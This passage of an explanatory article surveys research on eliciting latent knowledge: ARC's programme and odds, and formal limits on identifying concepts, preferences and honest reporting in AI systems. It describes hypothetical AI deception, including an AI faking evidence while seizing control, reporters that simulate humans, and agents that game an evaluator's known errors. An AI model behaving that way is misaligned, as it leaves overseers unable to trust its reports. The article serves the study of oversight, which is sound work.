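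ARC compares this to the first step of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so the remaining step is to update the estimate after each change that training makes. The researchers expect that step to be much harder. In a trained network, many small dependencies that their method ignores can become important, and the program needs information about which ones to track.

### What became of the diamond

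A method can predict a network's behaviour without identifying a concept. Suppose ARC's program could estimate how likely people would be to find something badly wrong if they investigated a plan. The estimate should jump when the AI starts trying to seize control, even if it had behaved well in every test. But it only estimates what investigators would observe. If the AI fakes the evidence so well that no investigation would ever expose it, the estimate stays low, for the same reason that a human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

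Christiano acknowledged this gap in a discussion of his plans. He suggested asking about a more thorough investigation, conducted at the most damning moment and after people had shut down every AI. He thought answers to such questions would provide most of what we want, though ARC would eventually have to return to the causes of observations.

ARC has largely stopped working on those for now. Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and says it is mostly on hold. He says that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he couldn't begin to explain how it would work, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. The part of the programme that would pick out the diamond is therefore the least developed, and the progress in 2025 and 2026 has been on a tool that this part would need.

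### Two bets and their odds

Christiano became executive director of ARC again in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and presents ARC's work as the most promising single backup. Wiblin also called ARC's work a theoretical backup plan when he introduced Christiano's lectures in November 2026.

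He says that success depends mainly on two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. People who simulate billiard balls or count primes are often surprised by the results at first, but in essentially every case somebody eventually works out why. (Matolcsi had a possible exception. The Hadamard conjecture says that certain grids of +1s and −1s exist in every size divisible by 4. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe it, but ARC had found no simple argument for it.)

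The other bet is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it, so gradient descent, which finds the networks, could also find the explanations. Mathematicians have explained by hand most of what they found by hand, which gives Christiano some hope, but he puts the odds at less than 50–50. The comparison may make the bet look more promising than it is, because mathematicians tend to study things they have some chance of understanding, whereas gradient descent keeps whatever lowers the loss.

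He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations automatically and efficiently, extending them to networks trained on real data, and answering questions that sampling can't. According to BetaKit, he told reporters in the autumn of 2026 that the chance of success was closer to 10% than 50%. In 2021 he gave a 50% chance of a worst-case solution to ELK, but that estimate isn't comparable because it had no deadline and didn't depend on one method.

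ARC can't yet explain even very small trained networks to its own standard. Its test set, AlgZoo, includes networks trained to find the second-largest number in a list, one of them with only 432 parameters. Christiano says explaining AlgZoo's networks would be a huge milestone. Because the bet is now so specific, he thinks there is a significant chance that, if it fails, ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

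## What proofs rule out and what they leave open

ARC has found no method that guarantees a correct mapping in the worst case, but that doesn't prove none exists. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to show the stronger claim that certain kinds of evidence can't determine the right translation, however much anyone collects. These arguments differ in their definitions of evidence and in which assumptions the translator may make.

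### Rabbits and permutations

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the speaker could mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", since whenever one of these is present, so are the others. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first has to work out which expression means "the same as". If the expression the linguist picks really means "belongs to the same animal as", the answers also fit "undetached part of a rabbit". Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever say and still disagree.

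He argued this from examples and never wrote out two complete manuals. He also thought no further physical facts, including facts about the speaker's brain, would settle the matter. But this kind of disagreement usually doesn't matter to an AI's owner. A diamond is in the vault exactly when all its undetached parts are, so both manuals lead to the same plans. The direct translator and the human simulator, by contrast, give opposite answers after a hidden theft.

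Hilary Putnam, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), gave an argument that does include a proof. Let s be any one-to-one rearrangement of all the objects in the world. Reinterpret every name so that it refers to s(a) where it used to refer to a, and reinterpret every predicate F as F′, where

F′(s(x)) is true exactly when F(x) is true

Every sentence then keeps its truth value. Suppose s exchanges a diamond in the vault with a glass copy in a shop and leaves everything else alone. "The diamond" now refers to the glass copy, and "is in the vault" now applies to anything whose counterpart is in the vault. The glass copy's counterpart is the diamond, so "the diamond is in the vault" is still true. Even a complete list of true sentences therefore doesn't determine what the words refer to.

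This makes no difference to a reporter that only answers whole questions, but it could matter to an agent with a goal about objects. If the agent combined the new reference of "the diamond" with the old meaning of "in the vault", it would guard the glass copy.

One possible reply is that "diamond" refers to whatever causes people to use the word. Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence, and that "causes" can be reinterpreted like any other word. David Lewis objected in 1984 that the constraint doesn't have to be a sentence that anyone believes. On his view, some properties are more natural than others, and words refer to the natural ones where possible. Being in the vault, for example, is more natural than having a counterpart in the vault. But Lewis treated naturalness as basic, which gives a programmer little guidance on how to identify natural properties.

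### Two factors that pictures cannot separate

A similar problem arises when machines learn from data. Researchers often assume that a few independent factors generate the data. In pictures of a vault, these might be the size of a diamond and the brightness of a lamp. A representation is "disentangled" if changing one factor changes only one number in it. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method is guaranteed to find such a representation from the data alone.

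Two factors are enough to see why. Let z₁ be the size and z₂ the brightness, each measured from its average and following a standard Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Now rotate them by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation doesn't change that distance, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard Gaussians. A program could draw u₁ and u₂ at random, convert them back to a size and a brightness, and produce the same pictures with the same probabilities.

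But if the size grows from 1 to 2 while the brightness stays at 1, the pair (u₁, u₂) changes from (1.41, 0) to (2.12, 0.71). A representation that separates size from brightness therefore mixes u₁ with u₂, and vice versa. The pictures give no reason to prefer either description, and other angles give infinitely many more.

The proof extends this to any independent, continuous factors by stretching each factor until it follows a Gaussian distribution, rotating them all together and then undoing the stretching. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for factors that aren't independent. Statisticians already knew much of this. They could separate signals that had been mixed linearly, as long as the signals weren't Gaussian, but Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen had shown in 1999 that this generally fails when the mixing can be nonlinear.

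A method could still find the true factors in practice, because real data may have structure that the theorem ignores and some models may naturally converge on the right solution (*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, 2020). But when Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of images, the results were discouraging. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Adding the strength of the method's penalty raised this to 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. Settings that worked well on one set of images matched or beat randomly chosen settings on another only 59% of the time. Nobody could tell good runs from bad ones without labels. The models were small and the images mostly toy ones, so the figures are weak evidence about large networks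 today.

Extra information can make the factors identifiable. Suppose each picture comes with the time of day, and the lamp's brightness varies more at night, with a variance of 4 where it was 1 by day. At night, the covariance of u₁ and u₂ is

(1 − 4)/2 = −1.5

so they are no longer independent, while size and brightness still are. Someone who assumes that the true factors are independent both by day and by night can therefore reject u₁ and u₂. The same test rejects every other rotation except those that merely swap the factors or reverse their signs.

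Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind in 2020. It allows nonlinear mixing but requires the extra variable to change the factors' distributions in enough different ways. Other researchers have used pairs of pictures in which only some factors differ, since a change in size alone would alter both u₁ and u₂. Locatello and colleagues also recommended letting the system act on its environment. Assuming the conditions for a natural latent can also restore identifiability.

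These results usually recover the factors without names and on an arbitrary scale. A few labels may be enough to identify which factor is the size of the diamond. It's harder to know whether the assumption holds for the concepts people care about, which may not change independently or match the factors that generated the data.

### Wants and mistakes

Learning a person's values from their behaviour requires separating what they want from how well they pursue it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) assumes an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation and how the world would respond. The observer must find a planner p and a reward function R for which p(R) is the person's behaviour.

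Any reward function fits, because the planner could ignore it and produce the behaviour anyway. The usual remedy for having too many hypotheses is to prefer the simplest. Suppose a guard checks the vault's lock every night but sometimes forgets:

| Planner | Reward | What the guard wants |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues the reward, but is forgetful | The diamond is safe | To keep the diamond safe |
| Does what the guard does, whatever the reward | Always zero | Nothing |
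| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the guard does, 0 for anything else | To do exactly what she does, including forgetting |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the guard does, 0 for anything else | To avoid everything she does |
| Acts as the first planner would for the opposite reward | The diamond is not safe | To lose the diamond, which she is bad at |

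Suppose describing the guard's behaviour takes a million bits. Each of the three middle rows adds only a short instruction, perhaps 100 bits. No pair can be much shorter than the description of the behaviour, because running the planner on the reward reproduces that behaviour. The reasonable pair in the first row also has to specify which actions are lapses. If this makes the pair 1,000 bits longer than the description of the behaviour alone, and the observer halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit, the reasonable pair gets 2⁻⁹⁰⁰ times the weight of a degenerate one.

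Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest possible in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue, but don't prove, that the reasonable pair is longer, because an account of human irrationality needs so much detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and the account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational. Even if the reasonable pair were just as short, a preference for simplicity would still hardly distinguish a guard who wants the diamond safe from one who wants it gone, because the last row takes only a few more bits than the first.

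The mistake could be serious. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever the AI does, it will fall short under at least one of them by at least half as much as the worst behaviour could.

Yet people infer each other's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would suffice. An observer might assume, for example, that when the guard says she regrets forgetting the lock, she usually means it. Their theorem also considers only behaviour. A scan of the guard's brain would add evidence, but somebody would still have to decide which activity counts as wanting something.

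### Extending a concept again and again

A 2022 forum post on the implications of automated ontology identification assumes that the problem has been solved and tries to derive something absurd. The assumed solution takes a predictor and labels for an "easy set" of cases, which people can recognise as easy and judge perfectly. It returns a reporter with two guarantees. The reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may wrongly answer "no", and it answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

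Developers could then add the new cases to the easy set, train another predictor and run the procedure again. No reporter gives a false "yes", so the developers can safely combine all the positive answers. If they can always find a predictor whose calculations help with at least one more case, the process can stop only when it has answered every case correctly.

This seemed too good to be true, because people extend their concepts to strange cases partly according to what they want. The organisers of one paragliding event distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers could sensibly have extended the distinction in several ways, and they chose one that suited their purposes. The procedure's training data contains only answers to factual questions, so it's unclear how the procedure would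 learn about such purposes.

A matching procedure could perhaps stop before it reached cases like this, but where it should stop may also depend on what people want. A diamond whose atoms formed a mirror image of the original would be just as good. A dog rebuilt as its mirror image might look perfectly healthy and then starve, because it couldn't live on any food that exists on Earth. A procedure would need more than geometry to accept the mirrored diamond but stop at the mirrored dog.

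The argument was never a formal proof, and readers found several gaps in it:

- One new case per round may not be enough to reach them all. Suppose a program can classify certain short texts, and each round teaches it to ignore one more space at the end. It improves forever but never learns to classify anything except those texts with spaces added. A guarantee that each round solves some fixed share of the remaining cases would avoid this.
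- Small errors add up. A predictor that is wrong once in 1,024 cases is almost certain to make a mistake somewhere among half a million new ones. Combining several predictors helps only if they fail independently, and different sensors still obey the same physics.
- Repetition can't create information, since an ideal reasoner would draw every justified conclusion from the original labels at once. The reply was that the rounds might simply be steps in working out those conclusions, which leaves open how much the labels contain.
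- The argument begins with questions that have a definite answer and ends with cases where people have to choose one. If the definition excludes the second kind from the start, even a perfect reporter needn't settle them. It could answer "ambiguous", and a planner could stick to plans where the answer is clear.

The most damaging objection is the one about ambiguity, because it removes the apparent absurdity. As the dog example shows, the reporter still has to recognise when a question is no longer clear. Never giving a false "yes" is also a much stronger guarantee than developers expect from ordinary machine learning. The argument about two settings with the same easy labels doesn't need repeated rounds, but the reply to it was that the same reasoning would also prove that no program can learn to tell cats from dogs.

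### Feedback and the weather reporter

Friedl and colleagues used causal influence diagrams to make ELK precise enough to prove a theorem about it. These diagrams are Bayes nets whose arrows represent causation, with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and its reward. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent can see that variable when it decides.

In the main example, an AI answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, which both the AI and the developers see. The developers reward answers they judge correct. Nobody has measured the sunshine itself, so the causal diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. The AI may still be able to infer whether the sun was shining, perhaps better than the developers can.

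In this framework, an agent is a rule that chooses a behavior for every possible change in the environment. It is robustly capable if it always chooses a behavior that earns the highest expected reward. Suppose the wind gauge jams and reports no wind, while the developers check the AI's answers against another weather station. A robustly capable AI that learns of the fault will stop repeating the gauge's reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

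An answer y to a question about Y is honest if no other answer is more probable according to the agent's own model:

P_agent(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_agent(Y = y′ | observations) for every y′

It is truthful if Y equals y. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will occasionally make an honest call that is false. So will a referee who ignores his linesmen because he wrongly believes they have taken bribes.

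Correct feedback rewards honesty. Suppose officials review every call on video after the match, without error, and pay the referee for each one he got right. If he is 70% sure that a player was offside, he can expect 0.7 of a payment for saying so and 0.3 for saying the opposite, so he does best by reporting what he believes. Random errors in the review needn't change this. If the officials are wrong 10% of the time, he can still expect 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 of a payment for the honest call, compared with 0.34 for the opposite one.

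Friedl and colleagues also prove that an agent's honest answers are exactly the true ones if it is capable enough and its observations settle the question. They use Richens and Everitt's theorem that any agent able to adapt almost perfectly to every change must have learned an almost exact causal model of its environment. An exact model would give the true answer a probability of 1, so a model with small enough errors gives it more than one half, which makes it the agent's best guess. The proof assumes that the answer doesn't affect anything else the reward depends on. This assumption would fail if an owner moved the diamond because of what the reporter said and only then checked the answer.

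Friedl and colleagues prove that, under the same technical assumptions, every robustly capable agent is dishonest if it can predict the evaluator's mistakes. Such an agent becomes an evaluation simulator, which extends the human simulator to evaluators that need not be human. For example, if a referee is graded against video and knows that the camera angle always makes certain players look offside, he scores higher by agreeing with the video than by reporting what he saw.

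Their impossibility theorem covers the case where the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty and is always right about the training examples. Later examples contain subtle faults that she would miss. The proof has three steps:

1. Define one reward for giving the answer that is most likely to be true, and another for giving the engineer's answer.
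2. During training these answers are always the same, so the same behaviour is best for both rewards.
3. Take an agent that pursues the second reward perfectly everywhere. It does as well as possible in training, so a training strategy that might produce any such agent might produce this one, though the proof doesn't say how often. On the later examples, it repeats the engineer's mistakes.

Economists can sometimes get people to reveal what they privately know. In an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, nobody gains by bidding more or less than the object is worth to them. This works because the winner actually receives the object, whereas a reporter has to keep answering honestly after it is deployed, when nobody rewards its answers.

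For some questions, developers can get round the theorem by observing the hidden fact and basing their feedback on it. Astronomers, for example, had only inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus until Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846 and corrected its predicted position by a degree. Friedl and colleagues don't expect such observation to be possible for every fact that matters.

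The theorem also assumes that the training strategy is "indifferent" between robustly capable agents, meaning that, as far as the developers know, it could produce any of them. The paper's abstract states the result more broadly, for every strategy whose feedback depends only on behaviour. But such a strategy can still favour some networks over others with the same score, for instance because gradient descent finds simpler ones more easily. If developers understood such a preference well enough to rule out the evaluation simulator, the proof wouldn't apply to their strategy. ARC considered penalties that might create such a preference, but found counterexamples to them. The approach remains possible in principle, but nobody has shown how to make it work.

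The theorem also doesn't cover methods that look inside the network, because the training data in the theorem includes the developers' observations and the agent's behavior and rewards, but not the agent's activations. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback. This adds evidence but doesn't guarantee success, because the engineer's labels alone still wouldn't rule out a probe that tracks her judgment.

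Friedl and colleagues also leave out ontology mismatch. They assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables and that every question refers clearly to one of them. This makes the result more worrying in one respect, because feedback may fail to produce honesty even in an AI that shares all our concepts. But the result doesn't show how much harder the problem becomes when the concepts differ. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model, but leave the question to future work.
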